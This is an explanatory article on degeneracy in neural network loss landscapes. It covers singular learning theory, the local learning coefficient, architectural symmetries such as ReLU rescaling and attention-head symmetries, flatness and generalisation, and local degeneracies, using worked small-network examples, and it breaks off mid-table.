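# Degeneracy in neural network loss landscapes: trivial symmetry or structure shaped by the data

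## What is degeneracy in a loss landscape, and how is it counted?

A neural network is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts these numbers until the network makes few errors on a set of examples. Usually, many of the trained parameters could still change, some of them by a lot, without affecting the network's error. Researchers call this freedom degeneracy.

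Some degeneracy follows from how the network's layers fit together and is present whatever the network has learned. The rest exists only at certain weights or for certain data, and researchers disagree about whether it reflects regularities in the world, accidents of training, or changes in the loss too small to detect.

### Parameters, functions and loss

A network's d parameters form a list w, which is a point in d-dimensional space. Each point determines one function from inputs to outputs, and the parameter-to-function map sends each point to its function. Different points can give the same function. For example, a network with two parameters, u and v, that multiplies its input x by u and then by v has output uvx. It computes the function 6x both when u = 2 and v = 3 and when u = 1 and v = 6.

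The loss measures how badly a function does. In *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, a survey of the field, Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) write it as two steps: the network turns an input into a prediction, and a cost function measures the gap between the prediction and the right answer. All the examples below use squared error, which is the square of that gap. Averaging the cost over the data points gives a single number for each w.

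The data distribution is how often each input, with its right answer, occurs at the source of the data. The population loss is an average over this whole distribution, while the training loss is an average over the finite set of examples collected from it. Most of the theory concerns the population loss, but a training run can use only the training loss.

For a fixed architecture and data distribution, the loss depends only on the parameters w. The loss landscape is the surface whose height above each point in parameter space is the loss at that point. A minimum is a point with no lower point nearby. The slope is zero at every minimum, so curvature is the first thing that distinguishes one minimum from another. With one parameter, curvature is the second derivative of the loss, and with d parameters it is described by the Hessian, a d-by-d matrix of second derivatives. Its eigenvectors are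 perpendicular directions in parameter space, and the matching eigenvalues are the curvatures along them. The loss rises like a parabola along directions with positive eigenvalues. If an eigenvalue is zero, the loss may stay level or rise more slowly than any parabola. The word degeneracy covers both cases, which cannot be distinguished using the Hessian alone.

### The single bowl of classical statistics

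Classical statistics developed around models such as linear regression, in which each parameter setting gives a different probability distribution. A neural network also becomes a statistical model if we treat its output as the centre of a probability distribution over answers. If we assume Gaussian noise, minimising squared error is the same as finding the parameters that make the data most probable.

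*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) calls a model regular if it meets two conditions. It must be identifiable, meaning that no two parameter settings give the same distribution. Its Fisher information, a matrix that measures how strongly the predictions respond to small parameter changes, must also be positive definite everywhere, so that every small change has some effect. A model that breaks either condition is singular. If a regular model can reproduce the true distribution, it does so at exactly one point, where the Fisher information equals the Hessian. All d eigenvalues of the Hessian are therefore positive there, and the landscape around that point is bowl-shaped.

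Much of the textbook theory assumes that bowl. Bayesian statistics describes learning as a probability distribution over parameters, the posterior, which narrows as data arrive. In a regular model the posterior approaches a normal distribution, as *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012) notes. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, uses the same picture to derive the complexity penalty for each parameter. After n examples, the plausible parameters fill a ball of radius about n^(−1/2) around the optimum. Its volume is about n^(−d/2), and minus the logarithm of that volume is (d/2) log n, so each parameter adds (1/2) log n to the penalty even if the model makes little use of it.

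Neural networks break the assumption. Even the network uvx is not identifiable. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (Murfet, Wei and colleagues, 2020) studies feedforward networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero. It shows that the Hessian of such a network has a zero eigenvalue at every parameter that reproduces the true distribution, so the loss there has zero curvature in at least one direction. One cause is that scaling a unit's incoming weights up and its outgoing weights down by the same factor leaves the network's output unchanged. *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (Watanabe, 2022) also classifies almost all other models that extract hidden structure as singular, including mixtures of normal distributions and matrix factorisations.

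*Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (2016) measured the Hessians of deep-learning losses and reported that they are degenerate, which is consistent with the algebra. It also found that training stopped at points with a small but non-zero slope and a few slightly negative eigenvalues, so a trained network is near a minimum only in a loose sense.

### Counting by volume

We need a measure other than d for how tightly a solution is constrained. We can derive one by measuring the volume of solutions around a minimum that are almost as good.

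Take a minimum and a small ball around it that contains no lower point. Choose a tolerance ε, and let V(ε) be the volume of all the points in the ball whose loss lies within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, so does V(ε). Sumio Watanabe, the mathematician who founded singular learning theory, found the general form of the decline:

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1), as ε approaches 0.

Here c is a positive constant, λ is a positive rational number and m is a whole number between 1 and d. Lau and colleagues apply this formula near a single solution and call λ the local learning coefficient, or LLC, and m its multiplicity. A lower λ means that the volume shrinks more slowly, so the solution is more degenerate. The theorem assumes that the loss is analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. ReLU networks do not automatically meet this condition.

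In a bowl, the points within tolerance form an ellipsoid whose d radii are each proportional to √ε. Its volume is therefore proportional to ε^(d/2), so λ = d/2 and m = 1. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) notes that this leading behaviour is the same for every data distribution, whereas in a singular model λ can fall below d/2. Murfet and colleagues therefore treat 2λ as the effective number of parameters near a solution, though it need not be a whole number.

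Lau and colleagues also interpret the exponent in terms of bits. Describing a location inside the ball precisely enough to keep the loss within ε takes more bits when the acceptable region is smaller. When m = 1, halving an already small ε adds about λ bits to the description. A regular model with a million parameters would need about 500,000 more bits, while a singular solution with λ = 1,000 would need about 1,000 more, however many weights the network has.

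Older work on "flat minima" used curvature for the same purpose, which works at a regular minimum. The volume there is proportional to ε^(d/2) divided by the square root of the Hessian's determinant, which is the product of its eigenvalues. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) explains that the formula fails at other minima because a single zero eigenvalue makes the determinant zero. Taken literally, it would give an infinite volume. According to *You’re Measuring Model Complexity Wrong*, the usual fix is to add a small constant to the zero eigenvalues. This makes the volume finite, but its size then depends on the constant.

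Curvature also changes with the units. Recording a weight as 10w instead of w divides the second derivative by a hundred, though the network is the same. Lau and colleagues prove that any smooth, invertible change of coordinates near the minimum multiplies volumes by a factor that stays between two positive constants. Such a factor can change c, but not m or the exponent λ.

The name "learning coefficient" comes from Bayesian learning, where Watanabe proved that λ replaces d/2 in the complexity penalty and that the expected error on new data falls as λ/n. Levine describes the link between these results and networks trained by ordinary gradient descent as an open question.

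### Four small landscapes

Four tiny networks illustrate the definition. The input x is a random number whose square averages 1, and the correct output is always 0. The networks output wx, w²x, (u+v)x and uvx, so their population losses are w², w⁴, (u+v)² and u²v². Every parameter ranges from −1 to 1.

For the one-dimensional bowl w², the points within tolerance ε satisfy |w| ≤ √ε. They form an interval of length 2√ε, which gives λ = 1/2.

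For w⁴, the condition becomes |w| ≤ ε^(1/4), the interval has length 2ε^(1/4), and λ = 1/4. The loss still has only one minimum and rises in both directions from it, but so slowly at first that the second derivative at the minimum is zero.

The loss (u+v)² vanishes along the whole line v = −u. The points within tolerance form a band around this line with area 4√ε − ε, so λ = 1/2 although there are two parameters. This is because, in the coordinates s = u+v and t = u−v, the loss is s² and does not depend on t. Murfet and colleagues use the term minimally singular for this type, in which the loss is locally a sum of d′ squares, λ = d′/2, and the remaining d − d′ parameters are free.

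The loss u²v² is zero whenever u or v is zero, so its minima form a cross made of the two axes. A point is within tolerance if |uv| ≤ √ε. For a given u with |u| > √ε, v can range from −√ε/|u| to √ε/|u|, so each arm of the cross is thin at its end and widens towards the centre. The total area within tolerance is 4√ε + 2√ε log(1/ε), where log is the natural logarithm. The second term dominates for small ε, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

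The table compares these with the ordinary two-dimensional bowl u² + v². The last two columns give the share of the parameter range within tolerance.

| Loss | Parameters | Zero Hessian eigenvalues at the origin | λ | m | Share at ε = 0.0001 | Share at ε = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| w⁴ | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1 | 10% | 3.2% |
| (u+v)² | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
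| u²v² | 2 | 2 | 1/2 | 2 | 5.6% | 0.79% |
| u² + v² | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.008% | 0.00008% |

Subtracting the number of flat directions (zero eigenvalues) from d and halving the result gives only a lower bound on λ. The bound equals λ for w², (u+v)² and the bowl. For w⁴ and u²v² it is 0, and if λ were 0 the volume would not shrink at all.

Counting the directions in which the loss stays exactly constant does no better. The loss w⁴ has none, so the count predicts λ = 1/2, twice the true value. At the centre of the cross, the loss stays constant if either u or v moves alone, but moving both by the same amount t raises it to t⁴, so it is unclear whether to count two free directions or one. Counting two gives λ = 0. Counting one gives the correct exponent but misses the logarithm, which at ε = 0.0001 makes the region more than five times as large as the band around the diagonal. Lau and colleagues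 give another example, u²v⁴, which has the same cross of minima as u²v² and the same all-zero Hessian at the origin, but its λ is 1/4. The two losses differ in how fast they rise away from the cross, which neither count includes.

Watanabe's review gives rules for such cases. If a loss is a sum of parts that share no parameters, their λ values add, so u² + v² has λ = 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. If it is a product of such parts, its λ is the smallest of theirs. For a product of even powers, each variable with exponent 2k contributes the candidate 1/(2k); λ is the smallest candidate, and m is the number of variables that tie for it. More complicated losses first need a change of variables that turns them into such products. Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964 that one always exists for an analytic function. The change of variables distorts volumes, so the candidate becomes (h+1)/(2k), where h records the distortion.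 Since h and k are whole numbers, λ is always rational. Finding the right variables for a realistic network is generally infeasible, so researchers estimate λ by sampling.

The "local" in the name also matters because m can differ between two points that both have zero loss and compute the same function. Near the point halfway along one arm of the cross, at u = 1/2 and v = 0, the loss is approximately v²/4, so λ = 1/2 and m = 1, while at the centre m = 2.

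### Architecture, accident or regularity

So far the target function has been 0. If it is x/4 instead, the loss of the network w²x becomes (w² − 1/4)², with minima at w = ±1/2. The loss is approximately quadratic near each minimum, so λ rises from 1/4 to 1/2. For uvx, the set of minima changes from a cross to the smooth curve uv = 1/4, and the multiplicity m drops from 2 to 1. For (u+v)x, the line of minima shifts to u + v = 1/4, but λ and m stay the same. Changing only the task therefore changed two of the three degeneracies.

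The loss (u+v)² can come from the architecture or from the data. In the network (u+v)x it comes from the architecture, which adds the two weights before using them. In a network with two inputs and the output ux₁ + vx₂, where the right answer is again 0, the loss depends on how the inputs are related. If they are independent, each with mean zero and average square 1, the loss is u² + v², a bowl with λ = 1. If x₁ and x₂ are equal in every example, the loss is (u+v)² and λ is 1/2. The inputs might be equal because they are readings from two accurate thermometers in the same room. They might also be unrelated quantities that happened to match in the three examples collected, in which case the training loss has a flat line that the population loss lacks.

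A degeneracy in a real network may be fixed by the architecture, be specific to the training run and dataset, or come from regularities that any representative sample from the same source would show.

Researchers weigh these possibilities differently. Zhao and colleagues attribute "much of this degeneracy" to symmetries, which are transformations of the parameters that leave the output or the loss unchanged, though they allow for symmetries that hold only on some data. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who has led much of the work on applying Watanabe's theory to deep learning, sets aside the "boring generic symmetries" of ReLU networks in his conversation with Filan, *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*. He finds the theory interesting for the degeneracies that differ from one kind of solution to another. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) give the data the largest role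 in *You Are What You Eat*. They argue that patterns in the data shape the geometry of the loss landscape, the geometry steers training, and training builds corresponding structure inside the network. Their position paper argues for this chain more than it tests it.

Several of these authors worked at Timaeus, a research group that brought singular learning theory into AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. In 2026, Timaeus researchers and members of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team founded Resolution, a nonprofit research organisation whose main subjects include learning theory.

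Changing the data shows whether a degeneracy comes from the architecture. The flat line of (u+v)x remains for any inputs and answers, but the flat line of ux₁ + vx₂ disappears once x₁ and x₂ are no longer proportional across the data.

Retraining on the same dataset with a different order of examples or a different seed (the number that fixes a run's random choices) tests whether a degeneracy is specific to one run. These changes leave the loss landscape the same and can affect only which point training reaches, so a degeneracy that appears under one seed but not others comes from the path that run took.

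Training again on a fresh sample from the same source separates an accident of the dataset from a regularity. A flat line that comes from three coincidental matches between x₁ and x₂ will disappear with the first new example in which they differ, while one that comes from two thermometers in the same room will remain. But if every sample comes from a single room, resampling will never show what the thermometers would read in separate rooms. Finding that out requires changing the data mix, which is the proportions in which different sources enter training.

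## Which degeneracies come from the architecture alone, and are they trivial?

Practical networks have many degeneracies that no change of data can remove, like the flat line of the network (u+v)x. Each comes from a generic symmetry, a change of the parameters that leaves the network's function the same wherever in parameter space we apply it. The function doesn't change, so the loss also stays the same for any data and cost function.

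### A catalogue of generic symmetries

A ReLU unit outputs max(0, z), and for any positive number c, max(0, cz) = c·max(0, z). Multiplying the unit's incoming weights and bias by c therefore multiplies its output by c, and dividing its outgoing weights by c cancels the change. For example, 2·max(0, 3x) and 0.2·max(0, 30x) are the same function. A negative c does not work, because ReLU treats positive and negative numbers differently.

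The function tanh, an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1, has no such rescaling symmetry, but it satisfies tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). Flipping the signs of a tanh unit's bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights therefore leaves the network's output unchanged. A layer of h units allows 2^h combinations of these flips.

Swapping all the weights of two hidden units in the same layer also leaves the network's output unchanged if the units apply the same function, because the next layer adds the same terms in a different order. A layer of 10 such units has 10! = 3,628,800 orderings.

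Two layers with no nonlinearity between them have a much larger symmetry. If the first multiplies its input by the matrix W₁ and the second by W₂, only the product W₂W₁ affects the output. Replacing W₁ with gW₁ and W₂ with W₂g⁻¹ leaves that product unchanged for any invertible matrix g. With h units between the layers, g is an h × h matrix, so the symmetry has h² parameters. In the smallest case, the network uvx, g is a single number.

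The same kind of product occurs in transformers, the architecture of most large language models. An attention head sets how strongly one position in a text influences another. It multiplies the two positions' vectors by the matrices W_Q and W_K to get a query and a key, and scores the pair by their dot product. The score depends only on W_Q·W_Kᵀ (the ᵀ marks a transposed matrix), so replacing W_Q with W_Q·g⁻¹ and W_K with W_K·gᵀ leaves it unchanged. Zhao and colleagues list this symmetry, a second one between the matrices that carry a head's content to the output, and the permutation of whole heads. In a model of width 768 with 64-dimensional heads, each head has 196,608 weights, and the two matrix symmetries give 8,192 independent directions, or about 4%, in which those weights can change without affecting the output.

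Other symmetries need no compensating change in the next layer. Batch normalisation subtracts a unit's average over a batch of examples and divides by its standard deviation. Multiplying all the weights into the unit by a positive c multiplies both the deviations from the average and the standard deviation by c, so c cancels. The softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities, depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same vector to each score's weight vector leaves the probabilities unchanged.

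| Component | Change that preserves the function | Kind | Free directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU unit | Scale incoming weights and bias by c > 0, outgoing by 1/c | Continuous | 1 per unit |
| Layer of h similar units | Reorder the units | Discrete | 0 |
| Tanh unit | Reverse all its signs | Discrete | 0 |
| Two linear layers joined by h units | Insert g and g⁻¹ | Continuous | Up to h² |
| Attention head, queries and keys | Insert g and g⁻¹ | Continuous | Up to (key length)² |
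| Attention head, values and output | Insert g and g⁻¹ | Continuous | Up to (value length)² |
| Weights before batch normalisation | Scale by c > 0 | Continuous | 1 per unit |
| Weights before softmax | Add one vector to every row | Continuous | 1 per input to the layer |

### Isolated copies and flat valleys

Discrete symmetries make copies of a solution elsewhere in parameter space. The LLC is local, so distant copies don't affect it. Continuous symmetries extend each solution into a curve or surface of equivalent solutions, which puts an upper bound on the LLC.

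Suppose that k continuous symmetries move a solution in k linearly independent directions. We can then choose coordinates near the solution so that k of them run along the set of equivalent solutions and the loss depends only on the other d − k. A smooth loss rises from a minimum no faster than some parabola. Any point whose d − k remaining coordinates are within a distance proportional to √ε of the solution is therefore within tolerance ε. Such points fill a volume proportional to ε^((d−k)/2), so V(ε) shrinks no faster than that, and

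λ ≤ (d − k)/2.

This argument does not depend on the data. It also covers a ReLU network that fits its target exactly, despite the kinks in ReLU, because a small change in the parameters changes the output by at most a proportional amount. If the loss is a quadratic bowl in the remaining coordinates, λ equals the bound. Any further degeneracy can only lower λ.

The argument applies only at ordinary points, where the symmetries move the parameters in k separate directions. The centre of the cross, u = v = 0, is not ordinary, because rescaling the weights of uvx there leaves both at zero.

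For most networks, the upper bound on λ is not much lower than d/2. A network with 10 inputs, 100 hidden ReLU units and one output has 1,201 parameters and 100 rescalings, so λ is at most 550.5 instead of 600.5. In a network with layers 1,000 units wide, each hidden unit adds about 1,000 weights but only one rescaling, so the rescalings lower the bound by about 0.1%. With two linear layers of square matrices, by contrast, half of the directions are free.

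### One function with two curvatures

The smallest ReLU network with a rescaling symmetry multiplies a positive input x by w, applies ReLU and multiplies the result by a. If the right answer is x and x² averages 1, the loss for positive w is

L = (aw − 1)².

The solutions form the curve aw = 1. On this curve, the second derivatives of the loss are 2w² with respect to a, 2a² with respect to w, and 2 for the mixed term. The determinant of the Hessian is 4a²w² − 4 = 0, so one eigenvalue is zero, and its eigenvector is tangent to the curve. The other eigenvalue is therefore the sum of the diagonal entries, 2(a² + w²). It is 4 at (1, 1) and about 200 at (10, 0.1), although the network computes the same function at both points.

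This is a problem for a long-standing idea about generalisation, a trained network's ability to do well on new data. As *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) recounts, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argued in 1997 that flat minima should generalise better because describing them takes less information. Most later measures of flatness used the eigenvalues of the Hessian. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) accepted that minima which generalise well tend to be flatter, but objected to the inference that flatness makes them generalise better. Rescaling changes the curvature but not the function the network computes, so it cannot affect how well the network does on new data. By several definitions of flatness then in use, a network that generalises well therefore has equally good versions at sharp minima.

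Rescaling can increase a network's sharpness without limit, but it cannot reduce it below a certain minimum. *Flatness and Generalization* (2026) shows that for a network that fits its training data exactly, the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues goes to infinity as any unit's scaling factor goes to zero or infinity. In the example, 2(a² + w²) has a minimum of 4 on the curve, reached only where a and w are equal. We can therefore infer little about the function from high curvature, but the lowest curvature along the curve is the same whichever version training finds.

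No single measure has replaced naive flatness. One approach corrects the curvature for the size of the weights. In the example, multiplying the second derivative with respect to w by w² gives 2a²w², which is 2 everywhere on the curve. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) is an early proposal for a measure unaffected by such rescaling of the weights. In 2021, *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* described the general problem as unsolved, because rescaling individual neurons could still change the available measures.

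Another approach treats all parameter settings connected by a symmetry as one point and measures flatness in the resulting smaller space. Zhao and colleagues cite Pittorino and colleagues (2022), who did this for permutations and rescalings. *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (2026) is a recent paper on this approach.

The LLC avoids the problem because it does not depend on the choice of coordinates. The exponent λ is 1/2 at every point of the curve, and only the constant c varies. At ε = 0.0001, the band of acceptable parameters extends about 0.007 to either side of the curve at (1, 1) but only 0.001 at (10, 0.1). An estimate made at a finite tolerance can partly reflect this difference, even though λ does not.

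### Are there other symmetries?

For tanh networks, the list of symmetries that come from the architecture is essentially complete. Zhao and colleagues report proofs from the early 1990s that, under certain conditions, two tanh networks computing the same function differ only by permutations and sign flips of their neurons. Zhang and Bölcskei (2026), in *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic*, add that in deep tanh networks too, all redundancy apart from reordering neurons comes from the identity tanh(−z) = −tanh(z).

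ReLU networks are harder to classify because of another identity, max(0, z) − max(0, −z) = z. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, settled the case of one hidden layer. Permutation and rescaling are the only symmetries on a dense set of parameters, meaning that some such parameters lie arbitrarily close to any given point. Apart from obvious redundancies such as units that could merge, every exception comes from that identity. Ramakrishnan gives an example with three hidden units, which computes

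max(0, x₁+x₂−2) + max(0, −x₁−1) + max(0, −x₂−1) − 6.

Reversing the signs inside all three units and changing the final −6 to −10 gives the same function. By the identity, each reversal subtracts the expression inside the unit. These expressions add up to −4, because x₁ and x₂ cancel, so the reversals add 4 in total and the new constant subtracts it again. The cancellation requires the three units' weights to balance exactly, so almost any small change to them destroys it.

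The example also exposed an error in earlier work on deeper networks. The main theorem of *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, 2023) was that every architecture with no hidden layer narrower than the input has a region of parameter space, with positive volume, where permutation and rescaling are the only symmetries. Ramakrishnan's network is a counterexample to a lemma in the proof.

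In *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) used stricter conditions that exclude such cancellations and proved more broadly that every ReLU architecture with at least two inputs and at least two units in each hidden layer has such a region. The maximum number of independent ways that small parameter changes can alter the function is therefore d − k, where d is the number of parameters and k is the number of hidden units. Rescaling thus accounts for all the flat directions that such an architecture imposes everywhere, and (d − k)/2 is the best bound that holds for every task. If a trained ReLU network has an LLC far below this value, most of the difference must come from its particular weights or its data.

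The word "most" in the title refers to architectures, so a network's weights can still lie outside the region that has no extra symmetries. Grigsby and colleagues call these extra symmetries hidden and describe four ways they arise. First, a unit may never activate. Second, two units in consecutive layers may never be active on the same input, so the weight between them has no effect. Third, a later layer may turn to zero the differences that some earlier weights produce. Fourth, the outputs of a layer may all lie in a flat subspace, so some changes to the weights of a unit in the next layer do not affect its response to any of them.

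Grigsby and colleagues also estimated how common these symmetries are in untrained networks. They drew 5,000 random sets of initial weights for each architecture and computed the gradient of the output with respect to the parameters at many random inputs. The number of linearly independent gradients is an estimate of how many independent ways the function can change. Among networks with four layers of weights, 25% reached the maximum possible number when the input and hidden layers had width 5, 48% at width 10 and 66% at width 15. With six layers of weights, the shares were 1%, 3% and 5%. A finite set of inputs can miss some of these ways, so the true shares may be higher. When the input stayed at five dimensions and only the hidden layers widened, the share fell slightly. These networks are very small and untrained, so the percentages do not carry over directly to large trained models.

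Removing surplus units would not eliminate all hidden symmetries. Grillo and Montúfar constructed a region of parameter space where no unit can be removed but the parameters can still move continuously without changing the function. In *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) built networks that have more than the standard symmetries, even though each pair of consecutive layers has only the standard ones. Examining a network one pair of layers at a time can therefore miss some of its degeneracy. Hidden symmetries do not depend on the data, since they preserve the function on every input. They are not generic, however, because they exist only in parts of parameter space.

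### In what sense are generic symmetries trivial?

Murfet calls generic symmetries "boring", which is fair when comparing solutions. Two ordinary solutions of the same network have the same k, so any difference between their LLCs must come from something else. The symmetries also contain no information about what the network has learned, but they do affect how training proceeds and where it ends.

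Gradient flow is an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps. In the example L = (aw − 1)², it changes a at the rate −2w(aw − 1) and w at the rate −2a(aw − 1). Both a² and w² then change at the rate −4aw(aw − 1), so a² − w² stays constant throughout training. The initial weights alone therefore determine which of the equivalent solutions training reaches. Training that starts at (0.1, 0.1) ends at (1, 1), where the curvature is 4, while training that starts at (10, 0.01) ends near (10, 0.1), where the curvature is about 200.

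Every ReLU unit has a similar conserved quantity, the sum of the squares of its incoming weights and bias minus the sum of the squares of its outgoing weights. Gegenfurtner and colleagues found that hidden symmetries give conserved quantities when they come from units that behave linearly on all the inputs they receive, but not when they arise because one layer hides structure created by the layer before it.

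Real training takes finite steps, which break the conservation law. If η is the step size and g is the derivative of the loss with respect to the product aw, each step multiplies a² − w² by exactly 1 − η²g². When noise in the data keeps g from settling at zero, small steps gradually bring a and w to equal size, which is the flattest point on the curve of solutions.

Discrete symmetries can constrain training as well. *Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning* (Ziyin, 2024) studies mirror symmetries, in which reflecting the parameters across a plane or a lower-dimensional subspace leaves the loss unchanged. Swapping two hidden units is one example, and its mirror is the set of parameters at which the two units have identical weights. Because the loss is the same on both sides, the gradient at a point on the mirror has no component pointing off the mirror. Two units that become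 identical therefore stay identical under gradient descent, whatever data they are trained on afterwards.

Ziyin also proved that weight decay, a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights, can make training end on a mirror. The midpoint between a parameter setting and its reflection lies on the mirror and is closer to the origin, so its penalty is lower. If weight decay is strong enough, every minimum lies on the mirror. This produces sparsity (some weights become exactly zero) for rescaling symmetries, low-rank matrices for rotation symmetries, and duplicate units for permutation symmetries.

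The product aw shows why the weights can become exactly zero. With weight decay, the loss is (aw − 1)² + γ(a² + w²), where γ is the penalty strength. For a given product p = aw, the smallest value of a² + w² is 2|p|, so the best solution minimises (p − 1)² + 2γ|p|. This gives p = 1 − γ when γ is below 1, and p = 0 otherwise. If the network had a single weight w instead of the product, the loss would be (w − 1)² + γw² and the best weight would be 1/(1 + γ), which is small for large γ but never zero. Both networks can represent the same functions for positive x, but the symmetry changes which function weight decay selects.

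According to Ziyin's analysis, noise from random batches can have the same effect without weight decay. Near a mirror, each step multiplies the distance from it by roughly 1 minus the step size times the curvature for that batch. Suppose the curvature is 1 for half of the batches and −1.2 for the other half, and the step size is 0.9. The average curvature is −0.1, so training on all the data at once would increase the distance by 9% per step. But random batches multiply the distance by either 0.1 or 2.08, so one batch of each kind shrinks it to about a fifth. In experiments on linear regression and matrix factorisation, Ziyin found that large step sizes produced sparse and low-rank solutions without weight decay, and that removing the symmetry eliminated these structures.

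Lim, Putterman and colleagues (2024), in *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof*, removed symmetries from larger networks in two ways. The first was to freeze a different random subset of each unit's incoming weights, typically at values much larger than ordinary initial weights, so that the units were no longer interchangeable. They proved that this eliminates permutation symmetries when the frozen weights are zero, and they expect it to eliminate rescaling symmetries too. The second was to replace the usual nonlinearity with one that mixes the units through a fixed random matrix, which provably removes both kinds of symmetry.

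They then trained pairs of networks independently on image classification and on a graph of research papers, and averaged the weights of each pair to make a new network. For standard networks, this average usually performs badly. Networks with frozen weights did best, even compared with standard networks whose units the researchers had reordered to match before averaging. The altered nonlinearity also helped, but less than reordering did. In other tests, removing symmetries made the loss fall more steadily along the straight line from initial to trained weights and sped up the training of Bayesian networks, which learn a distribution over weights instead of a single setting.

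These results are evidence that generic symmetries account for much of the irregular shape of ordinary loss landscapes. However, the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of symmetry, because freezing weights also leaves fewer to train. Both networks in a pair also had the same frozen weights, which may have kept their solutions close together for reasons unrelated to symmetry.

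## Which degeneracies appear only at particular weights?

Generic symmetries exist throughout parameter space. A network can also have local degeneracy, meaning free directions that exist only where its weights take special values, for example where one unit has no effect on the output or where two units do the same job. Two solutions of the same network can have different amounts of local degeneracy, so their LLCs can differ.

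### Idle, duplicate and linear units

If a hidden unit's only outgoing weight is zero, the unit has no effect on the network's output, so its incoming weights and bias can take any values. The outgoing weight must stay at zero, because changing it would let the unit affect the output again. If the incoming weights are all zero instead, the unit outputs the same constant for every input. Its outgoing weight can then take any value, provided that the next layer's bias changes to compensate.

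Two units with the same incoming weights and bias always give equal outputs. Only the sum of their outgoing weights matters, so one can rise while the other falls by the same amount. This gives one free direction for each unit in the next layer. These changes, like those that idle units allow, leave the network's function the same for every possible input.

A ReLU unit that never fires on the data outputs zero on every example, so all twelve of its weights can change without changing the loss, as long as it stays silent. In the first hidden layer, a unit with a non-zero incoming weight would fire on some sufficiently large input, so it is silent only because the data contains no such input. Units in later layers receive the outputs of other ReLUs, which are never negative, so a later unit with a negative bias and no positive incoming weights is silent on every input.

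A ReLU unit that is active on every data point behaves linearly on the data. With one input x, two such units contribute p₁(u₁x + c₁) + p₂(u₂x + c₂). This sum depends only on p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ and p₁c₁ + p₂c₂, so the six weights can vary in four independent directions without changing it. Rescaling accounts for only two of these directions. The other two usually depend on the data, since an input outside the range seen could turn one unit off.

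A weight matrix has reduced rank if its outputs fill fewer dimensions than its shape allows. Suppose a matrix turns every input into a multiple of (1, 2), and a unit in the next layer has weights p and q. With no nonlinearity in between, only p + 2q matters, so p and q can change along one direction without affecting the unit's output. A ReLU in between preserves this freedom, because max(0, 2z) = 2·max(0, z). A tanh generally removes it, because tanh(2z) is not proportional to tanh(z). Hitchcock and Hoogland test sampling methods on networks made only of matrices, which let them generate parameters with different, exactly known LLCs within one model.

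### Two tanh units where one is enough

Suppose that the right answer is a·tanh(wx), with a and w both non-zero, and that the network computes

a₁·tanh(w₁x) + a₂·tanh(w₂x).

Four independent parameters would give λ = 2. The only generic symmetries here are swaps and sign flips, which are discrete, so λ can be lower only at particular weights.

One way to fit the target is to switch the second unit off: a₁ = a, w₁ = w and a₂ = 0. Then w₂ is free, which gives a line of solutions. Near this line, let a₁ = a + r and w₁ = w + s for small r and s. Writing tanh′ for the derivative of tanh, the error in the output is approximately

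r·tanh(wx) + as·x·tanh′(wx) + a₂·tanh(w₂x).

If w₂ is not 0, w or −w, and the data contain enough different inputs, these three functions of x are linearly independent on the data. The loss is therefore zero only if r, s and a₂ are all zero, and it grows like r² + s² + a₂² up to constant factors. Each square contributes 1/2 to λ, so λ = 3/2.

The other way is to merge the units: w₁ = w₂ = w and a₁ + a₂ = a. This is also a line, along which a₁ is free. Near it, let w₁ = w + δ₁ and w₂ = w + δ₂. Expanding both units around w gives the error

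S·tanh(wx) + P·x·tanh′(wx) + Q·x²·tanh″(wx) + smaller terms,

where

S = a₁ + a₂ − a, P = a₁δ₁ + a₂δ₂ and Q = ½(a₁δ₁² + a₂δ₂²).

Let t = δ₁ − δ₂ be the gap between the two incoming weights. Multiplying out shows that

Q = (P² + a₁a₂t²) / (2(a₁ + a₂)).

When S and P are zero, Q = a₁a₂t²/(2a), which is proportional to t² as long as both units are in use. The loss contains Q², so it rises like S² + P² + t⁴. The two squared terms each contribute 1/2 to λ and the t⁴ term contributes 1/4, so λ = 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/4 = 5/4.

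Both lines have exactly one flat direction. They differ because moving merged units apart in a balanced way changes the output only to second order. Take a = 2, w = 1 and x = 1. If the merged units have outgoing weights of 1, raising one incoming weight by 0.1 and lowering the other by 0.1 changes the output by about 0.0064. On the switched-off line with w₂ = 0.5, raising a₂ from 0 to 0.1 changes it by about 0.046. With steps of 0.01, the first change falls a hundredfold to about 0.000064, while the second falls only tenfold to about 0.0046.

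There is a third line, on which w₂ = 0 and a₂ is free. It crosses the switched-off line where a₂ and w₂ are both zero, and the switched-off line also crosses the merged line where a₂ = 0 and w₂ = w. In every case the loss is a sum of two squares and one further term, which determines the difference in degeneracy:

| Place | Further term in the loss | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second unit switched off | a₂² | 3/2 | 1 |
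| Second unit has zero incoming weight | w₂² | 3/2 | 1 |
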